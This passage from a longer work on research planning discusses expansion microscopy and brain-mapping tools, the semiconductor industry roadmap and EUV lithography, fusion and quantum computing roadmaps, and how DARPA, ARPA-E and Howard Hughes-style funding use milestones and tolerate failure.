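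Boyden had taken a similar approach before he had his own laboratory, when he worked with Karl Deisseroth and others at Stanford University on optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. The researchers went through the forms of energy they could deliver to a brain, including mechanical, magnetic and optical energy, and separately considered ways to make chosen cells sensitive to each. This survey led them to light, but they also needed luck. Microbes had already evolved suitable light-sensitive proteins, and mammalian neurons turned out to contain enough of a chemical those proteins require, which the researchers could learn only by experiment.

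Boyden's later group at MIT arrived at expansion microscopy by asking what the opposite of current practice would be. Other researchers were building better microscopes to see smaller things, so the group enlarged the tissue. In BioTechniques' interview *From neurotechnology to philosophy*, Boyden says that adding water can increase a sample's volume 100-fold or even 10,000-fold. A 10,000-fold increase in volume is about 21.5-fold in each direction, so a light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres could in principle resolve about 12 nanometres in the original tissue. In practice, researchers have achieved about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough to trace densely packed neurons. The method also preserves labels for particular proteins, which ordinary electron microscopy mostly can't show. Boyden says his laboratory has taught the method to hundreds of groups.

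When choosing among branches, Boyden and Marblestone favour simple tools, which often work best in messy biological systems. They also value early failures that reveal something new. But they warn that some goals are not ready for a direct attempt. Apollo relied on established physics. In 1600, before calculus and mechanics, perhaps no amount of money could have put anyone on the Moon. A planner then would have done better to work backwards to the missing sciences and try to speed them up. Boyden and Marblestone think parts of neuroscience may be closer to where spaceflight was in 1600 than in 1960.

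### Gap maps and focused research organisations

Marblestone later co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that applies this kind of planning to science more widely. Its Gap Map is a public list of bottlenecks in many fields, each linked to tools, datasets or facilities that might remove it. The map makes it easier to notice when several fields need the same thing. It can't show that a proposed tool will work, and the entries depend on which problems its contributors recognise.

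Some of these tools are too large for one university laboratory and too far from a product for a company. Convergent Research builds such tools by creating focused research organisations, which are independent teams of full-time engineers and scientists with a definite technical goal and a limited lifetime. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this model, along with specialised start-ups, for building the shared equipment and datasets that brain emulation needs.

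One such organisation, E11 Bio, is working on cheaper brain mapping. An earlier proposal, Marblestone, Dudley and Boyden's *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly annotated connectomics technology?*, set out the approach, which would combine expansion microscopy with protein or genetic barcodes so that ordinary light microscopes could identify each neuron. Software can join two separated fragments that carry the same barcode, without a person tracing the gap.

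The barcodes don't need to be unique. A code of 25 binary digits has about 34 million values, so roughly 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Confusion is most likely where two neurons with the same code are also connected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would affect about 10 million of 80 billion neurons, and position could help tell many of those apart.

Researchers have used barcodes to match fragments across gaps in small samples, but they cannot yet map a whole brain this way. The codes have to reach almost every neuron, but one of the better viruses for delivering them through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. It is too early to judge from this case whether the organisational model works better than funding several university laboratories.

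### Routes missing from the tree

A tiling tree covers every possibility only in a logical sense. The branch "non-solar renewable energy" includes every such source, known or unknown, but a planner can fund only those someone has thought of. Sandberg and Bostrom compared more than a dozen scanning methods, but not expansion microscopy, because Boyden's group did not publish it until 2015.

People can also dismiss a route after someone has proposed it, as the Lundin committee did with lunar-orbit rendezvous. According to *Mapping the Mind* (Pool, 2019), the US National Institutes of Health rejected one application after another for expansion microscopy, and Boyden says people didn't believe it could work.

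The list of required functions may also be incomplete. Marblestone and Boyden (2014), in *Designing tools for assumption-proof brain-mapping*, point out that neuroscientists keep discovering new transmitters, cell types and signalling mechanisms. A tool designed to measure only the known ones could produce a very expensive map that lacks something essential. This favours tools that can measure many kinds of molecule, even if nobody yet knows which will matter.

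An incomplete tree can still reveal a bottleneck that several routes share. Two of NASA's three modes required a rendezvous, so the agency had good reason to develop the technique before choosing a mode, as Houbolt urged. Likewise, every microscope on Sandberg and Bostrom's list would have produced images that someone had to trace and interpret.

Suppose three known routes all depend on one missing function, which has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route's other parts have an independent 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.7³), or 33 percent. Finding a fourth route of the same kind raises this to 38 percent, but raising the shared function's chance to 70 percent brings it to 46 percent. A planner who had never thought of the fourth route could therefore still make the better choice by working on the shared function.

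The result changes if the unknown route doesn't need the shared function. Adding a fourth route with its own 30 percent chance raises the total to 53 percent, more than improving the shared function does. A bottleneck may look universal only because all the listed routes are similar. Proofreading seemed unavoidable when every plan relied on tracing the shapes of neurons, but barcodes may make much of it unnecessary. Before spending heavily on a shared bottleneck, a planner should therefore look for a route that avoids it.

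## Roadmaps shared by a whole field

Some bottlenecks involve a whole industry. A chip maker can't use a finer printing machine until other companies supply the coatings, masks and measuring instruments that go with it, and those companies won't develop them without some idea of when chip makers will buy. A shared roadmap gives all of them the same dates to work to.

### How people make a roadmap

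*Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020) describes the most flexible roadmap format as a chart with several horizontal layers and time running from left to right. The top layer gives reasons to act, such as market trends and customer needs. The middle layer shows the products or systems that would meet those needs, and the bottom layer lists the technologies, skills and money needed to build them. Suppose an electricity company wants to replace its coal plants by 2040, plans a fusion plant for 2038 and needs a tested wall material by 2032. A line joins these three entries, so if the material is three years late, everyone can see what else is at risk. In workshops, participants usually put sticky notes on a wall-sized copy of the chart and vote on which entries matter most.

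Motorola, the American electronics company, made roadmapping popular. It began using roadmaps in the 1970s, and in 1987 Willyard and McClees published its ten-year roadmap for car radios. The company also required a minority report, so that a promising product without general support would still reach senior managers. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace the practice further back, to a chart of space missions that NASA produced in 1963 and to later work at Boeing, Lockheed and the US Air Force.

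*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997) sets out a three-phase procedure for Sandia National Laboratories. In the preliminary phase, the sponsors agree on why they want a roadmap, who will use it and what it will cover. For a whole industry, this can easily take six months.

In the development phase, working groups start from a need and work down to technologies. Garcia and Bray's example is a car that gets 80 miles per gallon by 2005. The groups identify the technical areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and give each its own targets, such as a maximum vehicle weight. They then list the alternatives for meeting each target, estimate when each will be mature, and recommend which to pursue. If they recommend pursuing several in parallel, they also set decision points for choosing one or dropping one. The groups' report lists the problems that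 could block the effort and the areas the report leaves out.

In the follow-up phase, a much larger group criticises the draft, companies turn it into project plans, and everyone reviews it regularly. The procedure works backwards from the goal, adds dates, and involves enough people that the results may influence what they fund.

### The semiconductor roadmap

In 1991 the US government co-sponsored a workshop where 90 people drew up technical roadmaps for the American chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over in 1992 and divided the work among 11 technology groups. European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined in 1998, and the international roadmap appeared every two years from 1999 to 2015, with updates in between. The 2001 edition had 839 contributing experts, according to Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues.

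Its planning premise was Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double at regular intervals. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), contributors worked in the "spirit of a challenge" by asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on the trend. They first agreed on overall targets for each generation, and ITRS used those to guide the working groups' detailed chapters. These are some of the entries for lithography, the process of printing patterns on a chip with light:

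| Requirement in nanometres (nm) | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-pitch of memory chips (half the spacing of the finest lines) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Alignment error between layers | 46 | 32 | 23 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| Length of a processor's gates (its switches) | 65 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| Variation in gate length from printing | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

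Each half-pitch is about 0.7 times the one before. Since 0.7² is about 0.5, each component takes up about half the area, and about twice as many fit on a chip of the same size.

The bottom row is calculated from the row above it. The lithography group allowed a finished gate to differ from its intended length by up to 10 percent, and assumed that two-thirds of the variance came from printing and the rest from etching. For a 65 nm gate, printing could therefore contribute √(2/3) × 6.5, or 5.3 nm. This calculation turned a target for the whole chip into a specification that the maker of a single machine or chemical could work to.

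Each date in the ITRS was the year in which a factory would first ship chips in volumes above 10,000. Production tools, coatings and masks had to be ready a year before that date, and development versions two or three years before it. A mask maker could see from the 2010 column that customers would need production masks in 2009 and development masks by 2007 or 2008.

The working groups also coloured each cell. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one. Contributors called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002) defines a red brick differently, as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

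One red entry concerned the thin layer of insulation under each gate. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 1999 edition set its effective thickness for 2005 at 1.0 to 1.5 nm, and the 2001 edition tightened this to 0.8 to 1.3 nm. The red began in 2005 because ordinary silicon dioxide leaks too much current at such thicknesses, so manufacturers needed a different insulator. Intel put one based on hafnium into production in 2007. The colour had drawn attention to a real problem without prescribing an answer. But some readers took every number in the tables as sure to happen, whatever its colour, which ITRS described as a serious mistake.

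### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The clearest test of the 2001 roadmap is its forecast for the 45 nm generation, due in 2010. ITRS considered optical lithography unable to produce that generation and named two main replacements, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and electron beams.

This judgement was reasonable at the time. The finest half-pitch that a lens can print is roughly *k*λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and *k* is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.3 in production. With light of 193 nm and an NA of 0.93, the limit is about 62 nm. The next wavelength on the roadmap, 157 nm, would have lowered it only to 51 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which allows a much lower limit.

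But engineers found they could put water between the lens and the chip. This raised the NA to 1.35 and lowered the limit for 193 nm light to about 43 nm. By 2010, memory makers were printing patterns of roughly the planned size with the light they already used. They later made the patterns even finer by printing each layer in several passes. The industry dropped 157 nm light, and electron projection never reached volume production.

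EUV took much longer, partly because for years its light sources were too weak to print chips at a useful speed. In October 2018, about eight years after the planned date, Samsung announced that it had begun production with EUV, and TSMC followed in 2019. The 2001 roadmap was nearly right about when the industry would reach the target but wrong about which technology it would use. A company that had invested only in the recommended replacement would have waited years for customers, but chip makers who followed the size targets could switch to whatever worked.

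### Did the forecast fulfil itself?

The size targets may have come true largely because everyone planned to meet them. A chip maker that expected its rivals to reach 45 nm in 2010 had to get there by then too, and its suppliers were working to the same date. The roadmap was based on Moore's law, so its success in predicting the trend isn't independent evidence that the trend was natural. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader industrial arrangement, which makes its separate effect hard to measure.

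Shared expectations had limits, however, as other forecasts in the same edition show.

| Forecast in 2001 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 45 nm memory half-pitch in 2010 | Reached at about that time |
| A non-optical method for printing it | EUV production began in 2018 |
| Silicon wafers 450 mm across by 2013 | The industry stayed with 300 mm |
| Processor speeds doubling about every three years until 2010 | Speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s |

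The speed forecast, as given by Kahng, starts from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 and implies about 13.6 gigahertz by 2010, but ordinary desktop processors that year ran below 4 gigahertz. The industry had good reason to want faster processors, but they would have run too hot. The larger wafers failed for economic reasons, since equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly all their machines for the benefit of a few very large customers. A roadmap can help to fulfil a forecast when the forecast is physically achievable and the people who must do the work expect to profit.

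### Why it worked and why it ended

The industry had one measure, feature size, that improved continuously and mattered to almost everyone. It also had a theory of what shrinking transistors would do. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by *s* lets it switch *s* times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, which changes by a factor of 1/s × 1/s² × s, or 1/s². Its area changes by the same factor, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre. With *s* at 1.4, a new generation offers twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40 percent faster, for the same total power. This scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without excessive leakage, so the speed forecast failed.

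Each generation also yielded products to sell. Under the ITRS's assumptions, the cost of each function on a chip would fall by about 25 percent a year and the market would grow by about 17 percent, so sales could pay for the next round of research. Many competing suppliers worked on each requirement. As Garcia and Bray explain, chip companies could cooperate on manufacturing because they competed on designs. Frequent revisions kept mistakes in the roadmap from lasting, but they could also make a supplier's task harder. For one generation, the permitted error for isolated lines on a mask shrank from 9 nm in the 1997 edition to 3.4 nm in the 2001 edition.

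These conditions weakened. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about 19 in 2001 to four by 2015, and those left had less reason to share their plans. Shrinking transistors had become less rewarding, and phone makers and data centre operators wanted different things from a chip. The roadmap's 2015 edition was its last. In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, started the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which starts from applications and systems and then identifies the devices they will need. Kerr and Phaal describe it as an attempt to reboot the older roadmap.

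### Fusion plans and their budgets

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion that set out five funding paths. The most generous led to a demonstration power plant in 1990, and successively cheaper ones led to plants in 1993, 1998 and 2005. The plan gave no date for the lowest path, which kept spending roughly level and might never lead to practical fusion power.

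Planners at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory took a similar approach a year later. Kerr and Phaal quote them as saying that their plan was "not a roadmap of the most direct route" to fusion, because managers could change its pace as results, national needs and political support changed. The planners' report included a chart running from 1980 to 2008 with cautious, aggressive and accelerated versions.

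Congress briefly favored a fast schedule. A 1980 law set the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000 and called for the fusion budget to double within seven years. Instead, spending fell in real terms during the 1980s, and by the 1990s it was below even the lowest path in the 1976 plan.

The 1976 dates were never tested, so this history can't show whether they were right. Nor does it show that fusion is late only because governments didn't pay for it, though people often cite it as evidence of that. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has received many billions of dollars, yet its managers have moved the start of operations from 2016 to 2034. The planners in 1976 had to estimate the cost of machines nobody had designed, using physics untested at full scale.

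Fusion also has a continuous measure of progress, the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. Researchers raised it by a factor of several thousand between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. But the improved machines still produced no electricity to sell, so each step needed a new and usually larger public grant. Even with a good measure, progress slowed when the next machine became too expensive for one country's research budget.

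The US Department of Energy published a new fusion roadmap in October 2025, when private companies were already building several rival designs. The department aims to help them reach commercial scale in the 2030s by working on problems that most of them share, including materials, fuel supply and the "blankets" that would breed tritium around a reactor. This work can help whichever design succeeds, and it suits a department that pays some companies only when they reach agreed milestones. But the roadmap does not commit the government to a particular level of funding. It therefore gives Congress less information for its decisions than the 1976 plan, which estimated the cost of meeting each target date.

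### Quantum roadmaps for rival hardware

Quantum computing has many roadmaps with target dates, but each belongs to a single company. IBM and Google build quantum bits, or qubits, from superconducting circuits, while Quantinuum and IonQ use charged atoms and PsiQuantum uses light. These machines need different components, so a supplier of lasers for one may have nothing to sell to the makers of another. The companies publish their plans partly to attract customers and investors, a use Garcia and Bray recognised when they called a roadmap a marketing tool. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has begun evaluating such plans itself.

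IBM has published targets for long enough to check them. The first three in the table date from 2020 and the last from 2022.

| Processor and planned size | Planned year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eagle, 127 qubits | 2021 | Announced November 2021 |
| Osprey, 433 qubits | 2022 | Announced November 2022 |
| Condor, 1,121 qubits | 2023 | Announced December 2023 |
| Kookaburra, at least 4,158 qubits | 2025 | Not released in 2025; IBM gave the name to a different design, planned for 2026 |

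Meeting three targets exactly in a row is an impressive engineering record, but adding qubits is of little use if their frequent errors spoil the calculation. IBM presented another chip, Heron, on the day it announced Condor. Heron had only 133 qubits but made far fewer errors, and IBM based its next machines on it. Its main new processor of late 2025, Nighthawk, had 120 qubits. These newer chips can run longer calculations than Condor, although they would count as a failure by the 2022 roadmap.

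IBM now plans around logical qubits, each of which combines many physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors. By 2029, it aims to have a machine with 200 logical qubits that can perform 100 million operations. As a step towards this, its new Kookaburra processor is meant to combine a memory for logical qubits with a unit that computes on them. IBM also predicted that by the end of 2026 the wider research community would confirm a case of quantum advantage, in which a quantum computer does something better than any ordinary computer can. That prediction is harder to check than a qubit count, because someone may later find a faster method for the ordinary computer.

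The change of measure was probably right, but it makes IBM's success with qubit counts a poor guide to whether it will meet the 2029 target. That target depends on error correction working at a scale that nobody had tried when IBM set the date. The chip industry could keep one measure for decades because smaller transistors were nearly always better.

### What studies of roadmaps have found

Companies and governments have produced many roadmaps, and Phaal mentions a survey that found more than 2,000 public ones. Researchers have mostly studied how people make roadmaps, and have much less often checked whether the forecasts came true. Two Motorola employees reported in 2004 that roadmapping had brought the company more than half a billion dollars over the years, but the figure came from Motorola's own models.

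A 2003 study for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs reviewed 78 multi-company roadmapping initiatives, mainly in Europe, North America and Japan. In Phaal's summary, it advised organisers to build on an existing body such as an industry association, to involve decision-makers from the start, and to let industry own any roadmap meant for industry. It also found that participants need a sense of urgency. The semiconductor roadmap met all these conditions. However, the advice is about getting a roadmap used, and participants who follow it can still commit to a wrong one.

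*Agile Roadmapping* (O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston, 2021) points out that government roadmaps for science and technology rarely mention the limits of their data or analysis. It also notes that organisers need the right experts to make a roadmap, but find out who those experts are only by making it. It therefore recommends treating the first version as a diagnosis and using it to decide where to investigate further.

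Some of the warning signs are visible on the chart itself. If all the notes in one area come from physicists, the organisers should find out whether manufacturers agree. If a long line joins a laboratory result directly to a product, somebody has probably skipped the engineering in between. Participants can also mark how confident they are in each entry and how much they know about it, which helps to expose a popular forecast that no expert in the room supports. O'Sullivan and colleagues turn these ideas into five principles:

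- Fit the scope of the roadmap to the decisions that its users have to make.
- Allow enough time and money for the detail they need, and revise the allocation along the way.
- Change the focus and the participants as results come in.
- Check the chart systematically for suspicious patterns.
- Test whether the evidence is adequate, and stop when further rounds no longer change the main events or pathways.

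The stopping test measures whether the participants' understanding has stopped changing. In 2001 the lithography experts could have passed it while agreeing that 45 nm needed a non-optical method. O'Sullivan and colleagues call their principles preliminary and say researchers still need to test them in practice.

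## Milestones, stage gates and programme managers in research funding

Even when a roadmap identifies which problems matter, someone has to pick the teams, judge their results and stop funding work that is going badly. At the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), temporary programme managers make most of these decisions. The government set up DARPA in 1958, after Sputnik, to avoid further technological surprises. By 2018, the agency was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 managers. The Department of Energy has run ARPA-E, a much smaller agency with a similar model, since 2009.

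### The DARPA model step by step

The agency first hires a scientist or engineer from a university, a company or elsewhere in government as a programme manager for three to five years. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) explain in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that these managers design their own programmes. The managers talk to researchers and likely users, look for promising work that nobody else is funding, and then have to persuade the agency's leaders to approve the programme. At ARPA-E, which calls its managers programme directors, this can take up to 18 months of a three-year term, so most of them create only one programme.

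The pitch rests on a technical thesis, a claim that some specific advance has become possible and would make a large difference. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid. Applicants could propose new kinds of storage but had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the electricity industry.

According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), both agencies ask applicants, in effect, to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote as DARPA's director in the 1970s. In slightly shortened form, they are:

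- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams that will check for success?

An applicant who doesn't know the whole route can still answer these questions. The one about exams is the hardest, because the applicant has to say in advance what progress will look like.

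The manager then funds several teams, often with competing technologies. A $30 million programme might pay ten teams $3 million each. DARPA doesn't use outside peer review because it worries that reviewers mark down novel ideas. ARPA-E collects reviews, but its directors don't have to follow them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analysed the agency's internal data for the National Academies, found that 49 percent of the chosen projects would not have been selected if proposals had been ranked by score alone. Among proposals with the same average score, directors more often picked those that divided the reviewers. In later work, Goldstein and Kearney found that this preference did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

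Once work begins, teams report every quarter, and the manager can change a target, extend the project or end it. DARPA has varied most in how it uses this power. In the 1960s and 1990s it mainly backed good people and gave them freedom. Heilmeier relied on "go/no-go" milestones, as did Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Under Tether, the agency ended projects that missed them.

### Where the model fits

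Azoulay and colleagues think the model needs a mission that managers can divide into measurable goals. They doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to understand the human brain, because nobody has a practical measure of how well scientists understand the brain. The model also works best on an existing technology that few people have explored. A technology's performance often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and the agencies try to work near the bottom of a new curve.

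Finally, companies must have some reason not to invest. An energy start-up has to pay for expensive demonstrations and compete immediately with established suppliers, while a drug start-up can usually sell a promising compound to a larger firm.

This is informed judgement more than a tested result. Only two historians are known to have had access to DARPA's internal archives, and a single success like the internet can justify many failures, so a few years of data are weak evidence. All four authors had taken part in the National Academies' review. If they are right, the model suits a programme on fusion magnets better than a goal whose basic science is missing.

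### What readiness levels measure

Funders often describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the concept can work, and at level 4, the main components work together in a laboratory. Level 6 requires a prototype in a realistic environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. Most of the early ARPA-E projects began at levels 2 to 4, according to their teams. The agency later stopped collecting these ratings.

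Each rating applies to one technology in one intended use. An engineer who rates a fusion wall material at level 6 must know what heat and neutrons the wall will face, and therefore roughly what kind of reactor it is for. The scale can be used only after somebody has chosen a route, and it measures how far the project has come along that route. It doesn't measure how hard the next level will be to reach, and it can't be used to rate a solution nobody has thought of. Ratings for separate parts can also mislead, because two parts that have each reached level 5 may still fail when combined, as in the earlier missile example.

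### How ARPA-E changed and ended projects

ARPA-E's records show in unusual detail how reviews work in practice. In the data that the National Academies examined, directors ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. They changed the milestones of at least 45 percent of projects, and probably more, because the database recorded only additions and deletions. The average award was $2.3 million, and the average project gained $0.2 million in funding and half a year in time.

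Every quarter, directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover. About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter. Ending every project at its first red rating would have cancelled more than six times as many projects as the directors did. After a red quarter, a project had a 34 percent chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row.

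When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why. If the target had been too ambitious, the director might lower, postpone or drop it. If a team met a target easily, the director might make the later ones harder.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) report in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors changed project budgets and schedules more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects of similar final size. This comparison is observational, and directors mostly cut projects that were already struggling, so it doesn't show that the cuts did harm. Nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have produced. The records do show that a funder can hold frequent reviews and still end few projects, but not whether the same researchers would have done better if left alone.

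### Why rewarding early results discourages exploration

A review that can end a project also affects what researchers choose to try. Manso (2011) analyses this problem in *Motivating Innovation* as a choice between using a familiar method and exploring an untested one.

Suppose a project lasts two years and the familiar method has a 60 percent chance of succeeding each year. The new method has a 45 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. A researcher who tries the new method in the first year keeps it if it succeeds and otherwise goes back to the familiar one. The researcher earns the same amount for each success that counts.

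| Funder's rule | Expected paid successes, familiar method throughout | Expected paid successes, new method first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every success counts and the project always continues | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Every success counts, but a failed first year ends the project | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Only second-year success counts and the project always continues | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Trying the new method produces slightly more successes in total, so the funder should want it. But if the funder cancels after a bad first year, the researcher does better with the familiar method. If the funder pays only for later success, the researcher does clearly better by trying the new one.

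The funder can also learn from the order of results. In this example, a success followed by a failure can come only from someone who used the familiar method. Two failures are more likely from someone who explored (22 percent) than from someone who didn't (16 percent). Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays more for a failure followed by a success than for the reverse. Even someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails (*Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008).

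Tolerance of early failure alone would also reward a researcher who did nothing, so the contract has to pay well for long-term success. The funder must commit to these terms in advance, because a researcher who expects to lose the money after a bad year won't explore new methods. Prompt feedback also helps the researcher decide when to give up on a new method.

Tolerating early failure makes sense only when exploration is worthwhile. In the two-year example, that requires the new method to have at least a 43 percent chance of working. Below that, the funder should prefer the familiar method and can reward results from the start. In a five-year project, a 23 percent chance is enough, because the researcher has longer to benefit from a method that works.

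Manso and Florian Ederer tested the idea in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes the three contracts they compared: a fixed wage, half the profits from all 20 rounds, and half the profits from only the last ten. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance*, 80 percent of those paid for only the last ten rounds finished at the best location, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those paid for profits throughout. A short game can't show how large the effect would be over a scientific career. A replication began in March 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* lists it as ongoing.

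### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later said his funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had come too late.

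*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens by comparing standard NIH grants, which pay for a defined project for three to five years, with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation. The institute funds scientists rather than projects, usually for five years at first. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

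The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. They dropped people with no good match, which left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners.

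By the study's preferred estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39 percent and papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The gap opened only four or five years after appointment, so a three-year review would have missed it. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations among papers of the same year than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

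The study's main weakness is that the institute chose people it expected to do outstanding work, and there was no data on the runners-up. The blog Nintil notes that before appointment the Howard Hughes group already averaged 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group. Weighting can correct for differences that researchers measure, but not for a panel's ability to spot someone about to make a discovery. The extra flops are harder to explain if the institute simply picked better scientists, though Azoulay and colleagues accept that selection could still play a part.

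The institute also gave its scientists more money, freedom and feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. The institute's scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The results support long, forgiving grants for a small group of exceptional scientists, but it is unclear how well the approach would work for thousands of others.

Researchers funded by ARPA-E have to meet targets. *Funding Breakthrough Research* argues that the programme director does the exploring instead, by choosing a risky portfolio and accepting that some of it will fail. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues with a similar implication, that a funder who wants breakthroughs should start many projects and end the unpromising ones early. But the model assumes a fixed supply of proposals. Nintil objects that researchers who expect early cuts may never propose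 slow projects, which Manso's theory would also predict.

### Paying fusion companies for results

The US milestone-based fusion programme goes further than a stage gate because companies receive public money only after they reach agreed milestones. In May 2023 the Department of Energy selected eight companies to share $46 million over the first 18 months. Their designs included several kinds of magnetic reactor and two based on lasers. The early milestones were steps towards preliminary pilot plant designs and plans for solving the remaining technical problems.

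The department borrowed the idea from NASA, which in 2006 began paying companies in stages to develop cargo spacecraft. When one of them, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement and later brought in a replacement. Another, SpaceX, reached the International Space Station in 2012. But the cargo companies relied on familiar rocket physics, whereas no company has yet run a fusion power plant.

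The department said the eight companies had raised more than $350 million in new private funding by June 2024. In September 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems reported receiving $8 million after the department confirmed a test of the company's magnet technology. These results are useful, but they don't show whether any of the designs will make affordable electricity. Some of the investors might have invested without the programme.

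Payment on achievement limits what the public can lose, but companies must first find the money for the work, which favours those with rich backers. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac 2016) examines a related problem, in which the funder can't fully observe a team's ability or effort. In the model's best contract, the funder hands the project to the team and promises a price for success that rises over time, partly because repeated failure makes a team less hopeful. Even so, the funder typically gains by getting less able teams to stop earlier than would be best overall.

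### One final test for rival quantum computers

Fusion companies in the milestone programme agree on separate targets for their machines. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, instead applies a single final criterion to every kind of quantum hardware. Each company has to convince DARPA that by 2033 it can build a machine whose calculations are worth more than the machine costs to run. This avoids comparing rival designs by qubit counts, which mean different things on different machines.

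The initiative has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes a complete machine that could meet the criterion. In Stage B, which lasts a year, DARPA's experts examine the company's development plan, its risks and the prototypes meant to reduce them. In Stage C, the experts test the hardware. Any number of companies can pass.

DARPA announced the first group of nearly 20 companies in April 2025. In November it named 11 that had advanced to Stage B, with machines based on superconducting circuits, charged atoms, neutral atoms, light and silicon. A company that reaches Stage B has a concept that passed expert review, which does not show that its machine works. Because a final criterion gives little guidance on intermediate steps, the experts still have to judge those steps for each company. They also have to estimate what future calculations will be worth, which may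 be as uncertain as the hardware.

### How milestones fail and what can help

A team that helps set its own milestones has good reason to choose easy ones, especially if its funding depends on reaching them. Reaching an easy milestone is also weak evidence that a route is workable. Suppose a route has a 30 percent chance of being workable. If workable routes reach a certain milestone 95 percent of the time and unworkable ones 85 percent of the time, reaching it raises that chance only to 32 percent. If the figures are 80 and 20 percent, the chance rises to 63 percent. A funder should therefore ask how likely an unworkable route is to reach the milestone, and have someone other than the team answer.

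A team can also meet a measure without getting closer to the goal. In ARPA-E's storage programme, developers might have reached $100 per kilowatt-hour on paper by making generous assumptions about manufacturing. Evaluators have the same problem. Goldstein told Federal News Network that she counts patents as a proxy for innovation because lower costs and new products take longer to appear, although the aim of research is to create knowledge. It helps to use several measures and to test the system in conditions close to its final use. A funder may also need to replace a measure once it stops tracking the goal, as IBM did when it moved from counting qubits to reducing errors.

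Strict milestones can also eliminate good routes. If workable routes have an 80 percent chance of passing each of three successive gates, only 51 percent survive all three, along with 1 percent of unworkable ones. If teams get a second attempt at each gate, with the same independent chance of passing, 88 percent of workable routes and 5 percent of unworkable ones survive. Retries take time and money, but they are a cheap way to avoid losing a rare good route. They help less if a team fails both times for the same reason, such as a missing tool or a target set too early.

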